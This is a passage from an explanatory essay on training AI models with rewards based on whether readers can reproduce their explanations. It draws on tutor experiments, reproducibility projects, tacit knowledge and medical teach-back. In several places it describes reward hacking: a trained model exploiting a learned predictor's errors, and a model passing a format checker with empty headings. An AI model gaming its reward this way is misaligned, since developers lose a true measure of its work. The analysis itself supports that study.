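The developer also has to choose whether to test the reader on the explained problem or on a transfer case. Transfer cases are better evidence that the reader has learned a method, but somebody has to make them. For school maths, this takes little work. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite problems with new numbers or a new story, and kept a new problem only if Gemini, solving it again from scratch, got the answer it had first stated. Their finished dataset has 8,671 pairs of problems. At the hospital, a transfer case needs another set of records and another audited figure. Current explanations can also be too weak to produce transfer. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations from language models could teach people to choose the most informative example to examine next, in related tasks involving electric circuits,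 flowing water and searching a list. It concluded that the explanations weren't yet good enough to teach the strategy.

Whether the reader keeps the explanation during the attempt should depend on what the explanation is for. A protocol can be good even if a chemist needs it in front of her to follow it, and taking it away would mostly test her memory. But a maths student is supposed to manage without the tutor. Macina and colleagues replaced everything the tutor had said with the word "hidden" before the final test, so the student could see only what it had written.

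They also trained smaller tutors without some of these conditions. With all the conditions in place, an automated judge preferred the tutor's replies to a human teacher's 78 per cent of the time. This fell to 65 per cent when the tutor's words stayed visible during the test, and to 56 per cent when the test used the original problem instead of a transfer case. The student's gain on transfer cases, which training was meant to raise, was almost the same in all the versions, so measuring it alone would not have shown the difference. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

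Finally, the developer can show or hide the claimed result. An analyst who knows the claimed figure is 12 per cent can keep adjusting her method until she gets it. Hiding the figure prevents this, but it also makes the test stricter than real life, where she could use the figure to catch her own mistakes. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the verdict when they trained a model to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a Reddit post. To keep readers from anchoring on the verdict, they allowed the model to write only hints beginning with "Look for". But a hint can still imply the verdict. Before training, people recognised AI-written posts 65 per cent of the time when the hints suggested an AI author and 37 per cent when they suggested a human one.

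### How many readers it takes

Suppose that 50 per cent of analysts succeed with one explanation and 60 per cent with another, and a developer wants to find out which is better. By convention, the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of finding one where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of readers needed for each explanation:

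$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.5(1-0.5) + 0.6(1-0.6)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Other approximations give almost the same answer. The formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388, and MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389.

The two explanations together therefore need about 770 readers. If each reader spends four hours on the records and earns the \$20 an hour that Si and colleagues paid people to carry out research ideas, one comparison costs about \$62,000. Larger differences are much cheaper to detect. According to MRC CBU's table, the invented explanations A and B, at 30 and 70 per cent, would need only about 25 readers each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers, so smaller differences quickly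 become unaffordable to detect.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about each explanation, because the algorithm averages over thousands of noisy rewards. In principle, one reader per explanation is enough. With a baseline of 0.20, a success gives a gain of 1 and a failure gives −0.25. If 70 per cent of readers would succeed with explanation B, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, the same as the gain in the table. Even Macina and colleagues' 16 attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points when the true success rate is 50 per cent. Noisier rewards require more training episodes, and the developer still needs hundreds of readers at the end to find out whether the training worked.

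### Predicting the reader instead of asking one

A developer could cut the cost by collecting human attempts once, training a second model on them to predict whether a reader will succeed, and using that prediction as the reward. If the reader is a language model, the developer can skip the attempt and use the probability that the reader assigns to the correct solution, as in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025).

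Shu and colleagues built a system to predict human readers' judgements. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements about Reddit posts shown with hints from three leading models. The researchers then trained five small neural networks to predict from a post and its hints how likely people were to answer "AI". The networks took the internal representations of a larger language model, Qwen 3.6, as input, and the researchers averaged their predictions. If $q$ is the predicted probability that a person will judge the post correctly, the reward is $\log q$, minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. Because of the logarithm, a given increase in $q$ adds most to the reward for the worst explanations, where $q$ is lowest. Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

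Given two sets of hints for the same post, the predictor picked the one that had helped people more about 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half right. This rose to 72 per cent when people's accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 points. These figures probably understate the predictor's ability, because each set of hints had only about four human judgements to compare with.

Shu and colleagues then tested the trained model on new people and new posts. They also trained a model on ratings, using 18,891 choices that people had made between pairs of explanations. After statistical adjustment for differences between people and posts, the results were:

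| | Correct judgements | Normalised gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50.2% | – |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Trained on predicted human decisions | 63.8% | 0.27 |

This experiment comes closest so far to testing a reproduction reward against ratings. Readers did the same task as the model, and the reward depended, through the predictor, on whether people like them got it right. But readers only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and there was no long method to follow. The group that read the preference-trained model's hints was also fairly small (97 people against 325), and the researchers didn't run all the conditions on their website at the same time. The difference is still large enough that these problems seem unlikely to explain it. In a second task, identifying a US politician's party from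 a speech, the method raised accuracy from 50.7 to 61.7 per cent, but Shu and colleagues didn't train a model on ratings for comparison.

Training made three passes over about 1,130 posts, with eight explanations per post in each pass, so about 27,000 explanations had to be scored. Having one person judge each explanation would have taken only slightly more judgements than the volunteers had already made, so the predictor saved few human judgements. The larger benefits are that a prediction is much less noisy than one person's verdict, training doesn't have to wait for people to respond, and the developer can reuse the predictor in later runs.

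The predictor is a proxy, and a model can learn to exploit its errors, as it can with a reward model trained on ratings. The predictor had been trained on hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. Training then pushed a different model towards the hints the predictor scored highest, including those it overrated. It predicted that people would be right 71.2 per cent of the time with the resulting explanations, but their unadjusted accuracy was 63.7 per cent. For three models trained on other rewards, its predictions were accurate or too low.

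Shu and colleagues present the predictor as closely matching people's results, with an average error of 4.5 points across the four models and the two kinds of post. That average ignores the direction of the errors, and the model it overestimated was the one trained to score well with the predictor. Some of the 7.5-point gap may be ordinary error, since the predictor was 6 points too low for one of the other models. Most of the predicted improvement was also real, whereas the shopping chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose while its usefulness fell. Longer training against the same predictor could widen the gap, so a developer would have to keep testing new explanations on people and retraining the predictor on the results.

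### An earlier proposal

The idea of judging a text by what people can predict after reading it is older than these experiments. In a proposal now known as imitative generalisation, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, applied it to a different problem. Suppose a developer has billions of past cases with known outcomes and wants predictions about new questions. A neural network trained on the past cases may extend them to the new ones in ways that no sensible person would. A person would extend them more sensibly but can't read billions of cases. Christiano's solution is to search for a text $Z$, perhaps a few pages of assumptions, models and estimates, that captures what a person would have learned from the data. The best text is the one that maximises

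$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here $D$ is the set of past cases, each with a question $x$ and a known outcome $y$. $\text{Prior}(Z)$ is how plausible people find the text $Z$, and $f(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability a person would assign to the actual outcome if they took the text as true. After finding the best text, the developer has people use it to answer a sample of the new questions, then trains a model on their answers to predict how they would answer the rest.

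Some invented numbers show how the two terms trade off. People give one text a 1 in 10 chance of being true, and it leads them to assign a probability of 0.6 to each actual outcome. They give another text a 1 in 1,000 chance, but it leads them to assign 0.9. After 10 past cases the totals are −7.4 and −8.0, so the more plausible text scores higher. After 100 they are −53.4 and −17.4, so the less plausible text scores higher. A text's initial plausibility matters less as the number of cases grows.

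A reproduction reward has no equivalent of $\text{Prior}(Z)$, which is in effect a rating of the text. The texts also have different purposes, since $Z$ summarises what a large body of data teaches, while the analyst's page explains one calculation. But both methods reward a text for what readers can do with it, and human readers are expensive for both. Christiano also addresses this expense with a learned predictor, $f$, which is trained to imitate people's judgements.

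Shu and colleagues fixed their predictor before they trained the explaining model, but Christiano would keep training $f$ on human answers as the text $Z$ changed, so that it always had recent examples of the kind of text it was scoring. He also insists, in a reply to a reader, that $f$ must learn to predict what a person would conclude, never the outcomes themselves. If $f$ could already predict the outcomes without the text, it could give a useless text a high score. The same danger applies to any reproduction reward whose predictor uses information that the human readers lack.

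Christiano was excited about the idea but said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work. Searching for a good text might be much harder than training a network on the data directly. A person who has read a few pages also won't predict as well as someone who has spent years practising on the cases. He therefore considered letting $Z$ grow to the size of a library, or even trillions of words, with AI systems finding and debating the relevant passages for the human reader. In later comments he was less optimistic about this. He thought $Z$ might have to look a lot like a neural network's own parameters to compete with the network, and an analyst couldn't work from a page of parameters.

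## What science has learned about writing instructions others can follow

The methods section of a scientific paper, like the analyst's page, is supposed to let somebody who wasn't there repeat the work. Several large projects have tested published papers by having other people try to repeat the work. None of them trained the authors on the outcome, but they show what people leave out when nobody checks.

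### Reproducibility and replicability

Scientific fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently, sometimes in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results using the same data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtain their own data. A finding is generalizable if it also holds in other contexts or populations.

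The hospital's analyst tests reproducibility in this sense when she runs the model's code on the original records. Working from the written explanation alone is a stricter test, because she has the same data but must rebuild the code. Replication would need new data on the same question, such as insurers' records of the same hospital's patients.

A transfer case is harder to classify because it uses new data, as a replication does, but nobody expects the second hospital's figure to be 12 per cent. Its purpose is to test whether the reader can apply the method, whereas a replication tests whether the finding recurs. So neither version of the reward measures replicability, and a model could receive full reward for clearly explaining findings that don't replicate.

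### Cancer experiments that nobody could repeat from the paper

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, nearly all from the Nature, Cell and Science journal families. It completed 50 experiments, from 23 of the papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the project didn't complete the rest.

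The team first tried to write a complete protocol for each of the 193 experiments from the paper and its supplements, but couldn't do so for any of them. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or how densely the cells were growing. Thirty-nine needed what the team coded as strong or extreme clarification. In one of the worst cases, the paper left out how many cells to inject into the mice, how much of a light-producing chemical to give them, how long to wait before measuring the light, and how to calculate the ratios in the results.

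The team therefore had to ask the original authors about every experiment. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help at all or didn't reply. When the team asked for details, one laboratory replied that it had used a standard procedure. At least some of the original data were public for only four experiments, and the team never got any data for 68 per cent.

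Complete protocols weren't always enough either. The team published peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments and started 76 of them. Fifty-one needed changes once the work was under way, and the team could fully make those changes in only 21. In one experiment, the tumour cells were supposed to glow so that researchers could tell when to begin treatment. The disease progressed but no glow appeared, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find new timings. Another protocol required at least 80 per cent of the cells to express an added gene before anyone implanted them in mice. The team tried new cells and the original authors' suggestions, never reached 80 per cent, and gave up. The original claim remained untested, but because the protocol included a checkpoint, the team knew which step had failed.

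The papers date from 2010 to 2012, and the researchers who wrote them had little reason to write for someone repeating the work. Journals limited their space, and nobody's career depended on whether a stranger could follow the methods. The project is therefore good evidence of what experts omit by default, but it can't show how much they would have included if their success had depended on others being able to repeat the work.

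### Which machine-learning papers were easier to rebuild

Machine-learning papers are closer to the hospital's case, since the reader mainly needs a computer. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent.

He also recorded features of each paper. Success was associated with how readable he found the paper, how difficult the algorithm was, how much computing power it needed, and whether the paper specified the hyperparameters, which are the settings a researcher chooses before training. He found no significant association with whether the authors had released code, included an appendix or worked through a toy problem. The largest difference was in whether authors answered his questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers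 whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. Authors who reply may also write better papers, but the gap is so large that the answers probably helped. An AI model can answer questions at any hour, so a developer who tests readers on a fixed page leaves out one of its advantages over human authors.

In a follow-up, Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, argued that researchers should measure how long reproduction takes, instead of only whether it succeeds. He could date the start and finish of 90 of his successful attempts. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, though he wasn't working on them continuously. He then fitted a model that medical researchers use to study how long patients live:

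$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{x^\top \beta}$$

Here $\lambda(t \mid x)$ is the rate at which a paper with features $x$ gets reproduced at time $t$, if nobody has reproduced it yet. $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, and the weights $\beta$ determine how much each feature raises or lowers the rate. A paper that someone tried and failed to reproduce counts as one that would need more time, which seems more realistic than calling it irreproducible.

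Excellent readability multiplied the rate by 4.46 and low readability by 0.27, so with other features equal, the rate was about 16 times higher for a paper with excellent readability than for one with low readability. Raff describes these numbers as changes in the time needed, which is exactly right only if the baseline rate stays constant. A more serious problem is that the same person graded and implemented the papers, so he may have found some papers readable because the work went well.

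Another of his results is a reason not to judge a paper by its format. Papers with no pseudo-code (an informal outline of a program) were reproduced at about twice the usual rate. Papers that gave the outline as a list of steps were reproduced at about half the usual rate, though the second estimate is quite uncertain. This is probably because some authors used a list of steps in place of a proper explanation, not because pseudo-code makes a method harder to follow.

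### When readers have the data

A project called SCORE checked published claims in the social sciences on a much larger scale. DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, funded the project, which had 865 collaborators according to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports one part of the project, which took a random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 144 of them, and the team could reconstruct the data for another 38.

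Miske and colleagues then checked 143 of these 182 datasets. They rated 53.6 per cent of the papers as precisely reproducible and 73.5 per cent as at least approximately so, where "approximately" meant that an effect came within 15 per cent of the published one, or a p-value within 0.05. The looser standard alone raised the success rate by about 20 points. A developer deciding how close the analyst must get to 12 per cent could change the reward just as much.

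The reader's starting point can matter even more. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles that *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, published in 2024 and 2025.

| Starting from | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
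| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The teams often found the final analysis fairly easy to run, but had more trouble reconstructing how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded cases and built their variables. Missing raw data probably explains some of the difference too. The hospital's analyst also starts from raw records, so most of her difficulties will probably come before the calculation that produces the 12 per cent. A developer who saved time by giving readers a cleaned dataset would reward the model for explaining the easier part of its work.

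### Knowledge that doesn't reach the page

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It was cheap, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to for *The TEA Set* (1974) had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or phoning one that had a working laser, or by hiring somebody from it.

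Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles proved the work had been done but never contained enough for anyone else to do it. Other details were left out because the builders didn't know they mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Builders also thought some details mattered more than they did. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and couldn't make them. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and a third built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

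Collins calls this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, meaning abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. He did not rule out building the laser from text. A later article even listed manufacturers' part numbers, but one laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning its authors.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. A reward based on written explanations should work much better for some of them than for others:

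| Kind | What stops the knowledge spreading | What the reward could do |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back or has no room for it | Give the author a reason to include it |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realise that the reader needs it | Favour explanations that happen to include it |
| Ostensive | People can show it directly but can't convey it in words, diagrams or photographs | Very little, because the reader has only the page |
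| Unrecognised | The author does it without knowing that it matters | Help only if an explanation mentions it by chance |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | Nothing, so the reader must already have it |

The reward can only select among explanations that the model writes. If all eight explanations in a group omit the crucial detail, all eight readers fail, every explanation gets the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This is a serious limitation for laboratory work, where a model might know only what people have written down. It is less serious for the readmission analysis, because the developer can keep a log of every command the model ran. The analyst would still need the background skills required to follow the page.

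Collins's example was the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which is higher the more slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Physicists hung the crystal in a loop of thread, set it vibrating and timed the decay. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q of more than about $5 \times 10^7$, although a group there had reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ about twenty years earlier.

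A group in Glasgow finally managed it after a Moscow physicist worked alongside them. They learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to save time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs. The Moscow group had already written in a book that a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal was important, but they couldn't put the right amount into words. The visitor showed the Glasgow group how to grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a result.

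They had kept trying through months of failure largely because a visit to Moscow had convinced them that the Russians were careful and honest. Readers who trust an author may therefore succeed more often simply because they try for longer, so a reward based on readers' success could still slightly favor persuasive explanations.

### Reproducible errors and true results that fail

Before the visit, the Glasgow group sometimes got the same low Q in several runs and was tempted to accept it. The agreement was misleading because nearly everything that could go wrong made the crystal lose energy faster, which lowered the measured Q. So for years Western laboratories could reproduce a value that was too low, but not the correct one.

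A small model shows why agreement can't expose a shared error. Suppose two people measure a quantity whose true value is $\mu$. Both measurements contain the same systematic error $b$, and each also contains its own random error:

$$x_1 = \mu + b + \varepsilon_1 \qquad x_2 = \mu + b + \varepsilon_2$$

The difference between them is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. The shared error $b$ cancels, so the two people agree equally well however large $b$ is. The National Academies make the same point with an archery target, on which three arrows can land close together but far from the bull's eye.

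Suppose a new coding system at the hospital began to record some planned return visits as readmissions in the third year. Every analyst who follows the page will then find the 12 per cent rise. If the second hospital adopted the same system, the transfer case won't reveal the error either. Nor will an audit that relies on the same codes, because an independent standard helps only if its errors are different from those in the original data.

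True results can also fail to reproduce. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), another part of SCORE, tested 274 claims from 164 published papers on new data or on existing data that the original studies hadn't used. About half of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

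Some of the original claims were probably false. But a real effect can fail this test if the original study overestimated it. The median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting the effect that the original authors had reported. If the real effect was a correlation of 0.10 and the reported one was 0.25, the chance of detecting it falls to roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.10}{0.25} \times (1.96 + 2.65) - 1.96\right) \approx 0.45$$

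where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a point, and 1.96 and 2.65 are the points for the usual significance threshold and for 99.6 per cent power. So more than half of such replications would fail even though the effect was real and the team had done everything right.

Replications can also differ from the original study in ways that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

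Even the success rate depends on how success is defined. Thirteen ways of judging the SCORE replications gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. In a reanalysis, *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often don't contain enough information for a definite conclusion. A single reader's failure to reproduce the work is even weaker evidence, since she may have made a mistake.

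### What a reader needs on the page

These failures suggest what the analyst's page should contain:

- It should list the materials exactly. The cancer researchers needed catalogue numbers and strains of mice, and the analyst needs the date on which the hospital extracted the records and the versions of any software.
- The steps should be in order and start from the raw data. Removing duplicate records before or after linking each patient's visits could change the count.
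- Settings should come with some indication of how much they matter. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes could have saved months if it had known that a rough shape would do. The analyst might need to count readmissions within exactly 30 days but be free to group ages in fives or tens.
- The page should give a rule for each decision point. If a patient moves to another hospital and comes back, the analyst has to know whether to count one stay or two.
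- It should include some expected intermediate results. If the model had 41,200 admissions left after exclusions and the analyst has 43,000, she knows to look for her mistake in the exclusions. As with the final figure, though, she might just adjust her method until the numbers match.
- Known failures belong there as well, including what the model tried without success and what a typical mistake looks like.

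Collins suggests that scientists also report how difficult the work is, by stating how many attempts and how much time a result took at first and how many attempts and how much time it takes them now. Someone who expects to finish in an hour may decide after three that the method is wrong, when it usually takes a day.

This list is probably enough for repeating the analysis on the same records, but a transfer case requires more. An analyst at a children's hospital needs to know why the model excluded patients under 18 before she can decide whether to do the same. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AI systems for science should connect claims to evidence, explain how different inputs would change the output and make clear where a result stops applying.

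Having another model check each page against the list would be far cheaper than finding readers, but it would reward how the page looks. The model being trained could pass by writing six headings with vague text under each. Raff's results on pseudo-code suggest that human authors sometimes do much the same. The list is more useful for working out why readers failed, or for prompting the model before training so that at least some of its explanations include the details readers need.

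## What teach-back in medicine shows about checking understanding

Many doctors and nurses use teach-back to check whether a patient understood their instructions. Before the patient leaves, they ask him to explain the instructions to them, and they correct whatever he gets wrong. Waiting for people to fail is a slower way to find gaps in an explanation, and doctors and nurses often can't wait, because a patient may take medicine incorrectly at home.

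### One exchange about a medicine

Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, describe the method as a loop:

1. The clinician explains something.
2. The patient explains it back in his own words, or demonstrates it if it is a skill.
3. The clinician clears up any misunderstanding.
4. The patient tries again, and they continue until he gets it right.

Suppose a nurse tells a father on Monday morning that his daughter needs 5 ml of a liquid antibiotic twice a day for seven days. She says she wants to make sure she explained it clearly, and asks how he will give it at home. He says he'll give her a teaspoon in the morning and one at night until she's better. He has turned "twice a day" into specific times, which is a good sign. But he plans to stop when she's better instead of after seven days, and a kitchen teaspoon may not hold 5 ml. The nurse says she should have been clearer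 about when to stop. She explains that the girl will probably seem well before the course is finished, and gives him a dosing syringe. Then she asks what he'll do on Thursday if the fever has gone. If he says he'll carry on until Sunday, she can stop checking.

If she had asked him whether he understood, he would probably have said yes and meant it. *Does that make sense?* (Coleman, 2026) argues that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines the quality and safety of care. Clinicians aren't good judges either. In one study that Talevski and colleagues cite, 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could state it correctly.

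The nurse's remark about explaining clearly is a standard part of the method. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022) call it a framing statement in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*. It focuses on how well the clinician communicated rather than on the patient's ability, which may spare him some embarrassment. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) takes the same view in its *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings by Engaging Patients*, where the stated goal is to ensure that the clinician has explained things clearly.

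Like teach-back, a reproduction reward holds the explainer responsible for failures of understanding, since the model loses reward when the analyst fails to reproduce the work. In both cases, the explainer is only partly responsible. A patient's education and the complexity of his illness also affect what he can say back. This matters less to a nurse, who has to explain again whoever was at fault, but a developer comparing explanations needs a baseline showing how well the analyst does without one.

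### What the trials found

The most detailed figures on recall come from the EM-TeBa study, at a hospital in Delft. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of adults going home from the emergency department with a new medical problem. The 239 patients in the earlier group had the usual conversation with a doctor, and the 244 in the later group had the same conversation followed by teach-back with a nurse. A researcher then asked all the patients to state from memory their diagnosis, their treatment, their follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back, and repeated the questions by phone two to four days later.

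| Patients with an incomplete answer | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On any topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On any topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| On when to come back, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On when to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes. This is a large benefit for very little time, but the figures at discharge exaggerate it because the researcher's questions covered the same four topics patients had just practised with the nurse. The phone call is a better test, and by then the difference between the groups had fallen from 37 points to 19. The study also wasn't randomised, and patients and staff knew they were being observed.

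The Delft researcher didn't test patients on topics their doctor had skipped, a gap that matters more for AI training than it did in that study. Doctors told only 63 per cent of patients which symptoms meant they should come back, partly because nurses covered this when they fitted a cast. The researcher didn't ask the other patients about this, so the doctor's omission never counted as a wrong answer. Reproducing the work is a stricter test in this respect, because the analyst who has to calculate the readmission rate will get stuck if the explanation leaves out anything important.

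Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how well teach-back works. Talevski and colleagues examined 20 studies and judged it effective in 19, but they rated only four of the studies as strong and seven as weak, and only nine were randomised trials. The outcomes ranged from happiness to hospital readmissions, so a hospital can't use the count to estimate how much teach-back would improve any one of them.

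The count also seems generous. In a study of people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall, but the advantage was gone two weeks later. In a trial with emergency patients, it improved understanding of some topics but not others. In a trial at a telephone health service, both main results had p-values of 0.06, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Talevski and colleagues counted only one study as a failure, so their 19 successes must include at least two of these three.

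More recent reviews report mixed results. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 studies, five of them randomised. Patients' knowledge and self-care improved most consistently, while the results for readmissions varied. In one study it discusses, patients with heart failure retained more of what they had learned, but readmissions within 30 days did not fall significantly. *Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth* (2026) covers ten studies and reports that teach-back was consistently associated with better knowledge, confidence and self-management.

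However, *Teach-Back in Clinical Communication* (Vick, Pace and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of randomised trials in adults, found no consistent effect on knowledge. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis did find improvements in how well people followed health advice and in self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something. The evidence for these improvements was of low or very low certainty. Confidence can also rise without any gain in ability, as it did for the physics students who felt they had learned more from a lecture.

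Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. The favourable reviews mostly describe or count studies, including many that weren't randomised, and a count treats a small, short-lived improvement as a success. Researchers also use the term "teach-back" for different things. Shersher, Haines and colleagues (2021), in *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients*, called for standard definitions so that others could replicate the studies. Even clinicians who say they use teach-back may not be doing so. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60 per cent of the time but did so 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, they used it 53 per cent of the time.

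It seems likely that teach-back improves what people can say shortly afterwards. The evidence that they still know more weeks later is much weaker.

### Saying it and doing it

Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, in which staff taught parents and other caregivers to look after a child. The best results were for measuring liquid medicine. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4 per cent of caregivers in the teach-back group got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than 20 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent of those who had standard counselling.

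Teach-back probably didn't produce all of the benefit seen in these trials. The caregivers in Yin's trial also got picture-based instructions, a demonstration and a standard measuring tool. Only one of the nine trials cleanly isolated the effect of teach-back. In that trial, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed 85 caregivers a visual aid for the right amount of fluoride toothpaste, and added teach-back for about half of them. Those caregivers came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). In a small diabetes trial, teach-back and multimedia lessons worked about equally well. Some of the benefit in the other trials may therefore have come from better explanations rather than from checking whether people understood them.

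A 2024 trial by Carroll and colleagues shows that people can state an instruction correctly and still make mistakes when they carry it out. About two days after a child left hospital with a new liquid medicine, 93.4 per cent of caregivers in the teach-back group could state the correct dose. But when the researchers observed caregivers measuring the medicine at home, 30.4 per cent of the teach-back group made an error, compared with 54.2 per cent of those who had standard counselling. Only about 7 per cent of the teach-back group had misstated the dose, so most of those who measured it wrongly must have known what it was. Most of their errors must have been small, because doses in the group were off by only 1 per cent on average.

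For physical skills, clinicians can use show-back, where the patient demonstrates the skill instead of describing it. A patient can correctly say that she has to press her inhaler's canister as she starts to breathe in, and still press it too late. In a study of 42 hospital patients that Talevski and colleagues include, 86 per cent used their inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back with a demonstration, and all of them did after a second. A demonstration is better evidence than a recited instruction, but it still takes place in a hospital room with a clinician watching. Carroll's caregivers had also practised with the syringe in front of staff before they made their errors at home.

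People can repeat an instruction without understanding it even when no physical skill is involved. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take a tablet on an empty stomach. The patient can say those words back, or change them slightly to "before I've eaten", but neither answer shows whether she thinks a milky coffee counts as eating. Asking for her own words helps, because a paraphrase often reveals how she has interpreted the instruction, as it did with the father's "until she's better", but she can also paraphrase by just swapping one word for another. It's better to ask when she'll take the tablet tomorrow if she gets up at seven, has coffee straight away and eats breakfast at nine. This is a small transfer case, and she can't answer it by repeating what the doctor said.

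Some invented numbers show how much the question matters. Let $u$ be the share of patients who understand an instruction, and assume they all answer correctly. Let $r$ be the share of the others who give an acceptable answer anyway. Among the patients who pass, the share who understand is

$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,r}$$

If half of the patients understand and 60 per cent of the rest can repeat the words, 80 per cent pass, but only 62.5 per cent of those who pass understand. If only 10 per cent of the patients who don't understand can answer the question about tomorrow morning, 91 per cent of those who pass understand.

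### What a developer could borrow

Repair is probably the most useful part of teach-back for AI training. When the father gets the stopping rule wrong, the nurse learns which part of her explanation failed and fixes it immediately. A reward of zero gives a model much less information. Before the hospital's analyst opens the records, a developer could ask her to write down how she plans to count readmissions. If she plans to include scheduled return visits and the model had excluded them, the developer finds the problem in two minutes instead of an afternoon, and the model can revise the page.

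The developer would then have to decide what to reward. In teach-back, nearly everyone eventually passes because the clinician continues until they do. That is good for patients, but it makes eventual success nearly useless as a score. Extra attempts also give people more chances to pass without understanding. With the same invented numbers, suppose that patients who fail learn nothing from the correction and have another 60 per cent chance of repeating the words. Then 84 per cent of those who don't understand will pass within two rounds, and only 54 per cent of all who pass will understand. Real corrections usually teach people something, but the developer can't tell how much from the pass rate. A better test would be to give the revised page to a new analyst who hasn't heard the model's corrections.

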